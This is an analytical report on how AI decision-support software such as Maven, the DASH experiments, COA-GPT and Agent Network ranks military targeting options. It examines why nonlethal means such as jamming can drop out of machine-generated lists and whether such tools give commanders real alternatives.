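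In his October interview, Sankar said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download. Application developers choose which model to use. He claimed the change had no operational impact but published no comparison of the models' recommendations. Two staffs asking about the same relay could now receive different suggestions if their applications use different models.

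### Who uses the system

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps extended access from selected units to all its commands, including the reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training event, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO allies also use Maven.

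Many Maven users may never handle a target. The Marines now file routine situation reports through Maven, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the software's newer uses. So the number of users is a poor measure of how much targeting the software handles.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget, and moved it to Stanley's office. That office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to Newsroom America.

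### Where the software fits into the six phases

The table divides the work by who or what does it. "Recommended" means that the software proposes something and a person confirms it.

| Phase | Task | Who or what does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Setting objectives | People | Doctrine |
| | Linking targets to objectives | Recorded electronically; Maven's part is undocumented | 2018 doctrine |
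| 2. Target development | Combining data | Automated | Confirmed use |
| | Finding and prioritizing possible targets | Recommended | Confirmed use |
| | Flagging doubtful intelligence | Automated, but people decide what to do about it | Press reports |
| | Vetting, legal validation and formal nomination | Undocumented | Palantir lists only "target management" |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Calculating weapons' effects | Automated once a targeteer enters the data; Maven's part is undocumented | 2018 doctrine |
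| | Choosing a weapon | Recommended | Confirmed use; the ranking criteria come from demonstrations |
| | Comparing lethal and nonlethal means | Undocumented | None |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Approving targets | People | Officials' statements |
| | Dividing forces among many targets | Undocumented | Sankar's claim about planning 1,000 strikes |
| 5. Planning and execution | Sending the order | Automated after a person chooses the weapon | Demonstrations |
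| | Connecting sensor to weapon | Automated after a person approves the target | Palantir's claims |
| 6. Assessment | Showing the result of a strike | Automated | Demonstrations |
| | Judging whether the desired effect occurred | Undocumented | Defense One lists damage assessment as a core function, without details |

The most important gap for nonlethal capabilities is in phase 3. The ranking in the demonstrations resembles only parts of two of the phase's four steps. It assigns an aircraft to the target, which is part of capabilities assignment, and checks whether the aircraft can get there, which is part of feasibility assessment. The demonstrations show no counterpart to the first step, target vulnerability analysis, in which a staff would notice that they could jam the truck's receiver as well as bomb the truck. Instead, the user starts with a box around the truck and a list of things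 that can strike it. The demonstrated criteria also leave out the last step, the effects estimate.

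## How can nonlethal options drop out of a machine's list, and can software put them back?

Software that pairs targets with weapons chooses only from a list of available means that someone has loaded. It scores each one against the target and shows the user the best scores first. A jammer can drop out because nobody put it on the list, or because it scores so badly that nobody looks at it. Maven's scoring is not public, but researchers have published many formulas for the same kind of choice.

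### The assignment formula

Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. A force has several weapons and several targets, and wants to divide the weapons so that as little as possible of what the enemy values survives. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write about air defense and give the basic form:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

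A force has $M$ weapons to use against $N$ targets. $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys it. $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the force uses weapon $i$ on target $j$, and 0 otherwise. The target's chance of surviving weapon $i$ is $(1-p_{ij})$. Multiplying these chances for all the weapons used on the target gives its chance of surviving the whole attack, and multiplying that by $V_j$ gives the value that survives on average. The program looks for the assignment that makes the total surviving value across all targets as low as possible.

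If a target is worth 10 points and a bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying it, one bomb leaves 1 point on average. A second bomb of the same kind cuts that to 0.1.

The definition of $p$ matters most for nonlethal means. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on allocating weapons across a network of platforms, defines it as the "probability of destruction". By that definition, a jammer scores zero even if it silences a radio. It can compete only if somebody redefines $p$ as the probability of achieving the effect the commander wants.

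The basic form also requires the force to use each weapon on exactly one target, so holding fire is not an option. Other versions relax this requirement, such as *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), in which the force may leave a target alone.

### Scoring the radio relay

In the earlier example, the commander wants to silence the relay on the hill outside the town for two days during the river crossing. Suppose the relay is worth 10 points and $p$ is the chance that the brigade loses its link for the whole two days. The scores below are the average points remaining, so the lowest score wins. All the numbers are illustrative.

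| Means | Chance of success | Menu of strike assets only | Nonlethal means listed without estimates | Estimates filled in | Civilian loss and reuse added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet with a bomb | 90% | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** | 4.5 |
| Drone with a small missile | 80% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Jamming aircraft | 80% | Not listed | 10.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** |
| Cyber operation | 50% | Not listed | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
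| Request to the company | 40% | Not listed | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When the list contains only strike assets, the program ranks the jet first. The jet is the better way to bomb the relay, but the program has no nonlethal options to compare it with.

Next, someone adds the three nonlethal means without estimating their chances of success. If the program treats each blank as zero, all three score 10, the same as doing nothing. The user now sees five options instead of two, but jamming looks useless.

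With the estimates filled in, jamming ties with the drone, but the jet still ranks first. Jamming ranks first only when the score also includes harm to civilians and the loss of the relay after the crossing, when the town and the friendly force will both want to use it. The bomb adds 1.5 points for harm to civilians and the drone's smaller missile adds 1, and each adds 2 for wrecking the relay. Jamming adds 1 because it blocks the ambulance service's calls, and the cyber operation adds 0.5 because it might disrupt them.

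Counting reuse is consistent with doctrine. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked staffs to "account for reuse and reconstruction during later plan phases" when they estimate effects. In this example, jamming wins only if reuse is counted, because with the civilian points alone the jet would still beat jamming by 2.5 to 3. The jet would also win if the commander counted both additions at less than 40 percent of these values.

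The best plan, which is missing from the table, is to ask the company first and jam the relay only if it refuses. The company has a 60 percent chance of refusing, and jamming then has a 20 percent chance of failing, so 1.2 points remain on average. Under this plan, jamming can do harm only after a refusal, which adds 0.6 points. The total is 1.8, much better than jamming alone. To find this plan, a program has to consider acting, checking the result and acting again. Pytlak and colleagues work on a "dynamic" version of the problem that allows for this, though they designed it for waves of incoming aircraft and missiles.

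### What is on the menu

CSIS describes Maven demonstrations in which the menu of options is built for strikes. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a similar demonstration, in which a Pentagon official showed Maven weighing available assets and presenting a commander with options. The article describes the aim as finding the best course of action "for striking a specific target". Staffs may see the same narrow menu in combat, but this is an inference, because units can configure the system differently.

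A capability may also be missing from the list because the software has no data about it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, examined how AI could help resupply artillery with ammunition and plan each day's air sorties. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting the data, not writing the software. Individual units held much of it in slides or in spreadsheets they had designed themselves.

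They did not study jammers, but the problem would be the same. If a jamming squadron tracks its aircraft's readiness in its own spreadsheet, the program cannot offer those aircraft. Unconnected data could hide a bomber just as easily, so it puts nonlethal means at a disadvantage only if their units connect their data later than strike units do. The request to the company is the option most likely to be missing, because it belongs to no unit and a database of forces would have no entry for it.

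### Which means come with numbers

The gap in effectiveness data is the best documented cause. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), covers the group that builds the military's weaponeering tools. The group's tools and data supported more than 500 "kinetic strike packages" that year. For munitions, the main tool calculates a probability of kill, the $p$ in the assignment formula.

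Tools for other means are at very different stages:

| Means | Tool | Status in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs and missiles | JMEM Weaponeering System | In operational use |
| Cyber operations | Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE) | Version 4.1 deployed |
| Jamming | Joint Electronic Attack Prediction (JEAP) | In development; specialists help units in the meantime |
| High-power microwaves, which can disable electronics | JHAWKS | Test version, limited to one drone and one stationary source |
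| Influence operations | None described | Mentioned only in a heading |

This is an improvement on 2018, when the Joint Chiefs described such models only for munitions. A planner could now get a calculated estimate for a cyber operation against the relay, but would still have to ask a specialist about jamming it.

Even the work on JEAP, the jamming tool, has so far gone partly toward supporting guided weapons. JEAP is meant to predict how interference affects US guided weapons and how well US jammers work against enemy transmitters. For the first purpose, DOT&E reports work that includes an initial tool for GPS interference. For the second, developers had only started connecting JEAP to software that will show jammers acting on enemy transmitters.

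An estimate for a cyber operation can also go out of date. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* quotes General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, as saying that a guided bomb might stay useful for five, ten or fifteen years. A cyber tool may stop working as soon as the enemy fixes the flaw it exploits. Cyber tools are also harder to test, because testers need artificial networks to avoid damaging real ones. The Canadian Department of National Defence's *Cyber effects analysis and characterization* (2024) found that analysts had studied measures of cyber effects much less than measures of physical attack, partly because there are few direct observations to check the results against.

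Accurate estimates for individual weapons may still give a wrong result when combined. The assignment formula multiplies the target's chances of surviving each weapon, which assumes the weapons work independently. But the Pentagon's testers have studied how fragments that pierce a target's shielding make the parts inside more vulnerable to microwaves. A program that scored the fragments and the microwaves separately and multiplied the results would undervalue using them together.

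The gap in the data is documented, but the claim that any fielded program turns a missing estimate into a zero is an inference. Maven might instead show a blank, prompt for an expert's figure, or leave the jammer off the list. Leaving it off would again give the user the menu of strike assets.

### What the score rewards

The published formulas mostly reward destruction at low cost. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the force maximizes expected damage, with the cost of firing as a second objective. *Distributed Marginal Return* balances the value of surviving targets against the cost of the weapons. Neither formula has a term for civilian loss or later reuse. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes practical methods that match interceptors with targets using weighted measures of how both are moving.

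These choices are reasonable for air defense, where the target may be a missile about to hit a city. Applying them to the relay would leave out the considerations that made jamming the best option.

A cost term could help the jammer. If the bomb costs the equivalent of 1.5 points and a jamming flight costs 0.3, jamming beats the jet by 2.3 to 2.5 without any points for civilians or reuse. But keeping a jamming aircraft overhead for two days might take several flights, in which case the bomb would win again.

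The only publicly known criteria for fielded systems are time to strike, distance and fuel, which appear in Maven's demonstrations, and using the fewest forces, which appears in the older pairing programs. Maven may also use criteria that are not public.

Palantir does sell software that looks for danger to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, a Palantir application for targeteers that the US Air Force uses. The application's "collateral concern check" searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites within a set distance of a proposed target. Commanders choose the distance, the number of checks and most of the data, but the search always includes the no-strike list. Optional AI tools can look for signs of civilians in news reports, photos and social media posts.

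The article describes this as a check on a proposed target and does not mention a score for comparing means. With only that check, the bomb passes and keeps its score of 1 if nobody lives near the relay's hill, and jamming gets no credit for leaving the relay intact. A search by distance could also miss the ambulance service, whose headquarters may be miles away. Its patients are in danger because they depend on the relay, and a map of nearby buildings does not show that dependence.

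Some officers would want civilian protection to carry less weight in some wars. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told the magazine that such tools would not apply to stopping a Chinese invasion fleet. A staff planning that operation could reasonably set the civilian term close to zero. If that setting stayed in place for targets near a town, the ranking would be wrong there.

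### Which authorities and programs the system can see

A jammer may be available and effective but still need permission that the software has no record of. *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, found that classifying an action as electromagnetic or cyber "can dictate funding, responsibility, and authority", and that a clear line between the two is not feasible.

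The relay shows why. Flooding its receiver with noise is an electromagnetic attack. Sending it a radio message that makes its software drop the brigade's traffic looks more like a cyber attack, even though it might use the same antenna. The rules differ largely because limited power and line of sight usually confine jamming to one area, whereas a cyber effect may spread through connected networks.

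A program that filters options by authority needs a label for each action. If someone labels the radio message "cyber", it may drop off the list of a commander who has authority only for jamming. The opposite mistake could put an unauthorized action on the list. Olson and colleagues suggest describing each action by how it reaches the target, how far its effects spread and how much of the outcome is settled before launch. Storing those details in the software could be more useful than storing a single label.

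Secrecy could have a similar effect. Some cyber capabilities are so sensitive that few people know about them, and a system that hides them from everyone else is working properly. But a user who sees no cyber option for the relay cannot tell whether none exists or one is above their clearance.

The confusion over categories is documented, but its effect on a machine's list is an inference. Public accounts do not describe how Maven records authorities or handles the most secret programs.

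### Whether the nomination presumes a strike

If the target's record already specifies destruction, the jammer's zero is correct. Better data on jamming would not change the result, because the program would still be rating the jammer on destruction.

The 2018 doctrine documents this in older software, the Joint Targeting Toolbox, which nominated targets "for attack". The habit went beyond software. Under a photograph of Shayrat airfield in Syria, which US cruise missiles hit in 2017, the Air Land Sea Application Center commented that planners view such targets in terms of how to destroy them "without exploring potential NK means". ("NK" stands for nonkinetic.)

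CSIS's account of the Maven demonstrations also doesn't mention a step for stating the desired effect. Real nominations in Maven may skip this step, but this is an inference.

WARPATH, a program for tracking work on targets, may also help. It is being developed by the group that builds the weaponeering tools, and according to DOT&E, users will be able to link desired effects to the tasks in an operational plan. If the relay's entry listed the desired effect as the brigade losing its link for two days, a pairing program could fairly compare the bomb with the jammer. But the program would have to use that entry in its score, and DOT&E does not mention any connection between WARPATH and Maven.

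### How fast results come back

Weaponeers can improve their estimates by comparing them with what happened. For strikes, the Pentagon has built the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository, which collects mission reports, weaponeering data and video, partly to check the weaponeering tools against real strikes. In fiscal 2025, its developers connected it to more sources for operations in the Middle East and Africa.

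DOT&E describes nothing on the same scale for jamming or persuasion, and the Canadian researchers say cyber effects are hard to measure partly because direct feedback is difficult to get. Strike data therefore have a documented advantage. It is unknown whether any pairing software penalizes options for thin evidence, but the possible effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose the success rates in the scored example came from 500 bombs, of which 450 worked against targets like the relay (90 percent), and 5 jamming missions, of which 4 worked (80 percent). The standard error, a common measure of how far an estimate may be from the truth, is about 1 percentage point for the bomb and 18 for jamming. A cautious program might subtract one standard error from each estimate, leaving 89 percent for the bomb and 62 percent for jamming. With civilian loss and reuse included, the bomb then scores 4.6 and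 jamming 4.8, so the program ranks the bomb first.

The gap could also widen over time, because each time the staff chooses the bomb, the program gets another result for bombs and none for jammers.

### The case that software widens the choice

Human staffs had most of these problems too, and software may be easier to correct. Air Force Brigadier General Ryan Messer recalls in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal* (2026) that air operations centers always had a cell for nonkinetic effects, usually in a back room, "a very dark place". Other planners seldom asked for its input until they wanted to add something to an operation.

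Software could list jammers, cyber teams and radio broadcast units beside jets on every user's screen, so planners would see them even if nobody had invited their specialists to take part. An officer who has only ever planned air strikes would still see the alternatives. Adding a capability to shared software could also reach many headquarters at once, while changing each staff's habits might take years.

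Software can also examine many more combinations than staff officers, who would have time for only a few. Five means of acting on the relay give 31 possible combinations, from a single bomb to all five together, and 200 such targets give 6,200. According to Pytlak and colleagues, recent methods can efficiently assign more than 10,000 weapons and targets, so adding a few hundred jammers and cyber teams need not slow the program much.

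Faster checks of authority could help the slow options most. Planners told Deptula in 2015 that getting approval to strike a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. If a program showed on the first day that the request to the company needed an ambassador's consent, the staff could ask for it immediately instead of discovering the requirement just before the crossing. Maven already has a searchable library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies, and a similar one could cover authorities, though people would still have to give the permission.

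Automation could also free staff to work on nonlethal options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If a headquarters gave just 20 of the freed posts to specialists in jamming, cyber operations and persuasion, it would have as many people working on nonlethal options as on the rest of its targeting.

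This is a strong argument about what software makes possible, but it does not show that headquarters use the software this way. According to CSIS, US forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as was possible before Maven. Commanders therefore used at least some of the time saved to strike more targets, though this does not rule out a wider choice of means as well.

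### Tools that include nonlethal means

COLE, the cyber tool, is the clearest example of fielded software that generates nonlethal options. Planners use it to model an enemy network, look for weaknesses and predict what an operation would do. Its "attack-path optimizer" automatically generates and tracks engagement options. For the relay, it might list several ways into the control software, including some no analyst had thought of.

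According to *COLE*, a flyer from the tool's developer, Applied Research Associates, the tool was first used on networks at several levels of classification in fiscal 2021. It takes in nightly updates from a national database of software flaws, which partly addresses the problem of estimates that expire. In fiscal 2025, developers completed initial work on adding radio links between devices, which would make the tool more useful against a target like the relay.

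Public accounts describe COLE analyzing cyber operations but do not show it ranking them against bombs or jammers. If it does not, a planner would have to compare COLE's best option with the others by hand or through a connection to another program. DOT&E reports how many strikes have been supported, but not how many operations COLE has supported. The group's tools have more than 18,000 user accounts, with no separate number for COLE.

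Other projects are less advanced, or less is known about them. *Air Force, Strategic Capabilities Office Aim to Develop Cyber Planning Tool* (Edwards, 2024) describes Project IKE, a planned tool for cyber operations. *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) describes an Army effort to move targeting data faster for lethal and nonlethal fires. The sample problems in a US Air Force experiment on battle management software included electromagnetic, space and cyber problems as well as long-range strikes. Air University's *Implementing AI/ML Tool Suites for Cyber and Information Operations* poses the automatic pairing of cyber and information capabilities with targets as a research question.

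By January 2026 the Joint Staff had also set up its own nonkinetic effects cell to bring cyber and other nonkinetic means into the planning of operations worldwide. In *Targeting the Mind*, Posey proposes a method for such cells to turn nonkinetic possibilities into effects that the existing targeting process can use. A cell could supply information a pairing program lacks, such as an expert's estimate for jamming the relay or the name of the official who can approve a request to the company.

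The most direct attempt to put lethal and nonlethal options on one list is still at the research stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory is seeking prototypes that plan jamming, cyber operations, information operations and strikes together. The laboratory will judge proposals on how fast they plan, how well they allocate resources, and whether their courses of action outperform those planned separately for each kind of warfare. A successful prototype could rank jamming the relay against bombing it. But the reported aim is to improve "lethality and survivability", so a prototype could also score well by using the jammer mainly to help the bomber get through.

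## Do machine-generated courses of action give a commander real alternatives?

Software can now give a commander more options than a staff could, and much faster. In the best published result, nearly all of the options were workable. But the US military has published counts of options and errors but no measure of how much the options differ, so it is unclear whether a commander receives real alternatives or many versions of the same strike.

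Doctrine requires a course of action to be adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable from the others. A judge can apply the first four tests to one course alone but must compare courses to apply the fifth. If software offers ten ways to bomb a radio relay and all ten would work, it scores 100 percent for validity but gives the commander no alternative to bombing.

### The DASH experiments

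The most detailed evidence comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Companies and an Air Force team write software alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. The organizers then compare the results on simulated problems with those of people working without the software.

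In the first experiment, the software had to identify which actions toward something on the battlefield were possible, permitted and desirable. These actions could range "from targeting to rescue to resupply", according to Henley's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). The battle managers worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

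The second experiment, in July 2025, covered target-weapon pairing. The Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the task as finding the best available weapon system "to destroy an identified target". In that wording, the goal is destruction, although the scenario also included space systems and cyber capabilities.

The third, in September 2025, came closest to planning. The software had to produce "battle courses of action", sequences of actions that fit the commander's intent. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives examples such as long-range strikes, electromagnetic problems and moving aircraft to another base. These are larger than a single engagement option but much smaller than a plan for the river crossing.

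| Experiment | Speed | Number of options | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | People with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions from the software | Software errors about as common as human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | Errors about as common as human ones; about 70% valid for one company's software |
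| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | More from at least one tool than from people; no count published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

Some of the figures for the second experiment conflict. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, recalled the software taking about 8 seconds against 16 minutes, or 120 times faster, and producing 10 options against 3. They may have been describing different tools or different parts of the event. In both accounts, the software was much faster and produced more.

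The gap between 97 and 48 percent in the third experiment is the most striking result, but it compares the best of several tools with people in general. The official account gives no scores for the other tools and does not explain how judges decided which options were valid.

The test was also hard for the human planners. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that the organizers deliberately took them outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems involving several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience.

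People and software received the same background material, about 20 pages of guidance and data. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, and the best tools did not. This advantage would matter in a war, when staffs would also have to use unfamiliar capabilities at short notice. But the company with the 97 percent score had first standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters would need somebody to do the same work for its own jammers, aircraft and cyber teams, and to keep it up to date.

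Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The tools accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and which forces to group together, which covers much of the "who, where, when and how" that doctrine requires of a complete course of action. But in the Air Force's model of the process, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out, so the rest of the plan would still need work.

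### Options that would not have worked

After the second experiment, General Claude told The War Zone that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He said, for example, that the software might match a target with a weapon that uses an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds, which can block the sensor's view. He expected developers to fix such mistakes and blamed them partly on the two-week schedule. Ohlund said that one change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

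In the third experiment, staff introduced weather by hand because of limits in the simulation, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the experiment does not show that developers have solved the weather problem. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in that experiment. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not to use unchanged.

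Mistakes like the infrared one matter more when the options are alike. Suppose each of ten options has a 30 percent chance of failing. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten fail is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on infrared weapons that fail in cloud, and the chance of cloud is 30 percent, the chance that all ten fail is also 30 percent. Ten similar options can therefore be little safer than one, even though each looks just as sound on its own.

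### Options that people had missed

The best evidence that software can broaden the range of options people consider comes from the second experiment, which included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that this made them aware of options outside the Air Force. In its article *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger says that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance plane. A satellite might do the job without putting the crew in danger.

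Klein found this pattern among fire officers. Experience brings one familiar response to mind, and they stop searching. Mucheberger thought the software was valuable because it could suggest means "that you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". He also admitted that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he might not recognize a bad suggestion about them.

His example is about gathering information, not acting on a target. The officers also partly credited the scenario, which presented them with unfamiliar capabilities. A printed list of those capabilities might have had some of the same effect. DefenseScoop does not report how often a team chose an option it had overlooked, or whether any of those options was a nonlethal alternative to a strike.

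The third experiment offers a more direct reason to expect nonlethal suggestions. Its background data included both jammers and missiles, with their probabilities of defeating particular targets. A tool using this data could propose jamming to the airman who knew nothing about electronic warfare. It would also have an estimate of the jammer's effectiveness, which real systems may lack. The published results do not show how many of the proposed courses used a jammer, or whether any used one instead of a weapon.

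Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe decision-support software for senior commanders that could point out unusual behavior by an adversary and suggest ways to "mitigate or deter" the risk. They give this as an illustration of what such tools are for, not as a test result.

### Three hundred ways to hit one target

In the second experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check one company's set for a single problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 of those solutions would be wrong. The truck-mounted relay, which stops for 20 minutes at a time, would have left long before the officer finished.

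The software ranked its recommendations, and sometimes listed reasons for them, so officers could start at the top. Ranking makes a long list manageable, but it also makes variety among the first few entries more important. When software ranks options by a single score, small variations on the top option are likely to score almost as well. The first option might be a jet bombing the relay from the north, and the second the same jet approaching from the northwest. Jamming could be the best nonlethal option and still rank 40th.

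Ohlund illustrates multiple courses of action with a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each route would have its own risks and need different support, such as cyber operations, refueling or the suppression of air defenses. These differences are useful, and some might pass doctrine's test, which counts differences in the direction of the main effort and in how units work together. But the cyber operation in this example supports the bombing rather than replacing it. To offer an alternative to bombing, the software would have to vary what doctrine calls the primary mechanism for accomplishing the mission.

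Later experiments have not produced published figures that would help answer this question. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger event, MASH, which combined several AI tools. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, quotes Ohlund as saying that such teams could greatly expand "the volume of viable options available to commanders". The data analysis was still under way, and more options need not mean more varied ones. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports findings about workload and teamwork from another DASH experiment, in which a Space Force officer led the crew, but gives no count of options.

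### COA-GPT: a template for distinct plans, with two commands

An Army project applied doctrine's tests more explicitly. For *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory connected OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective on the far side. The friendly force had tanks, infantry, aircraft, a mortar and a scout.

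The instructions required the model to explain, in a template, why each course was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. "Complete" had a narrower meaning than in doctrine. A course was complete if every friendly unit had a command. The commands named a unit and a place or target, but no time.

The list allowed only two commands. One sent a unit to a location and had it fight any enemies along the way, and the other sent it to attack a particular enemy unit. The human expert who played the same scenario had the same two choices. No course could include jamming, deception or an offer to let the enemy withdraw, however clearly the template called for distinct plans. In any case, the mission required the force to destroy every enemy unit. The courses were all attacks, though there could still be real differences in where units crossed and what they attacked.

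The test did not measure whether the courses were distinguishable, either. The paper's prompt asks for a single course of action. Goecks and Waytowich generated five courses for each version of the system and ran each one ten times. They scored each run by adding points for crossing bridges and eliminating enemy units and subtracting points for retreats and losses. Without human help, the text version beat earlier AI methods on average. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of the expert's average score, though it lost more friendly units, perhaps because it gave each unit only one order at the start.

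Feedback improved the plans but probably also made them more alike. The spread in scores shrank as people gave feedback, such as an order for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. Goecks and Waytowich attribute that spread mainly to differences among the courses of action, because the game is nearly deterministic. A commander who corrects every draft in the same way could also end up with better but less varied plans.

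More than two years later, in July 2026, the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders can now direct COA-GPT by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap in other AI models. Its program manager says it lets soldiers "generate and compare" options, but the Army still calls it experimental and has not reported how much those options differ from one another.

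Few researchers seem to have tried to build software around the whole doctrinal process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that most of it concentrates on the AI, the simulation or the wargame and pays little attention to the steps planners follow. A tool that receives "destroy all hostile forces" as a fixed mission skips mission analysis, during which staffs make some of the most important choices.

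### Agent Network: options within seconds

The Pentagon is also building tools that generate options without a request. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. They turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

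The announcement states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. It does not specify whether an option is a target, a way of acting on a target, or a plan for an operation. If the agents present ten newly discovered radio relays, the commander can choose which one to attack but does not yet have a choice of means.

When options arrive within seconds, any comparison of lethal and nonlethal means is left to the software unless the commander stops and asks for one. The same is true when 1,000 strikes are planned in four hours.

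Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts that agents are reliable enough. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. His objection is weaker against a system that can work in many steps or call on other programs, such as a weaponeering tool. A defense intelligence official outside the project raised the more practical concern that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

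CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* is more optimistic, concluding that smaller staffs generate better options faster than large traditional ones. The Pentagon's AI office, which leads Agent Network, funded the research.

### How similar are language models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a nonmilitary study, measured the variety in more than 70 language models' answers to open-ended questions. It reports that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models give similar answers, sometimes sharing long stretches of wording. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the same general pattern in 23 models and 13 languages. If the same holds for military plans, asking a second model would add less variety than a commander might expect.

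The size of the effect is in dispute. Researchers usually convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how close the lists are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same question will look fairly similar by this measure. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above the 0.8 threshold that the original paper treats as convergence. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. The original paper's best-known example is metaphors about time, which it describes as forming two clusters, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found one dominant comparison and many rarer ones.

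If nine in ten of the model's answers are to bomb the relay and one in ten is to ask the company for help, the model can produce an alternative, but a commander whose staff asks only once or twice will probably not see it. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting the second option at least once is 19 percent after two tries and 65 percent after ten.

Measures of similar wording can also mislead a staff about whether courses of action differ. "An aircraft will bomb the relay at midnight" and "An aircraft will jam the relay at midnight" differ by one word but give the commander a real choice. Two long descriptions of the same bombing could share few words without giving the commander a real choice. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) finds a similar problem in mathematics, where common measures of diversity do not reliably show whether solutions use different approaches.

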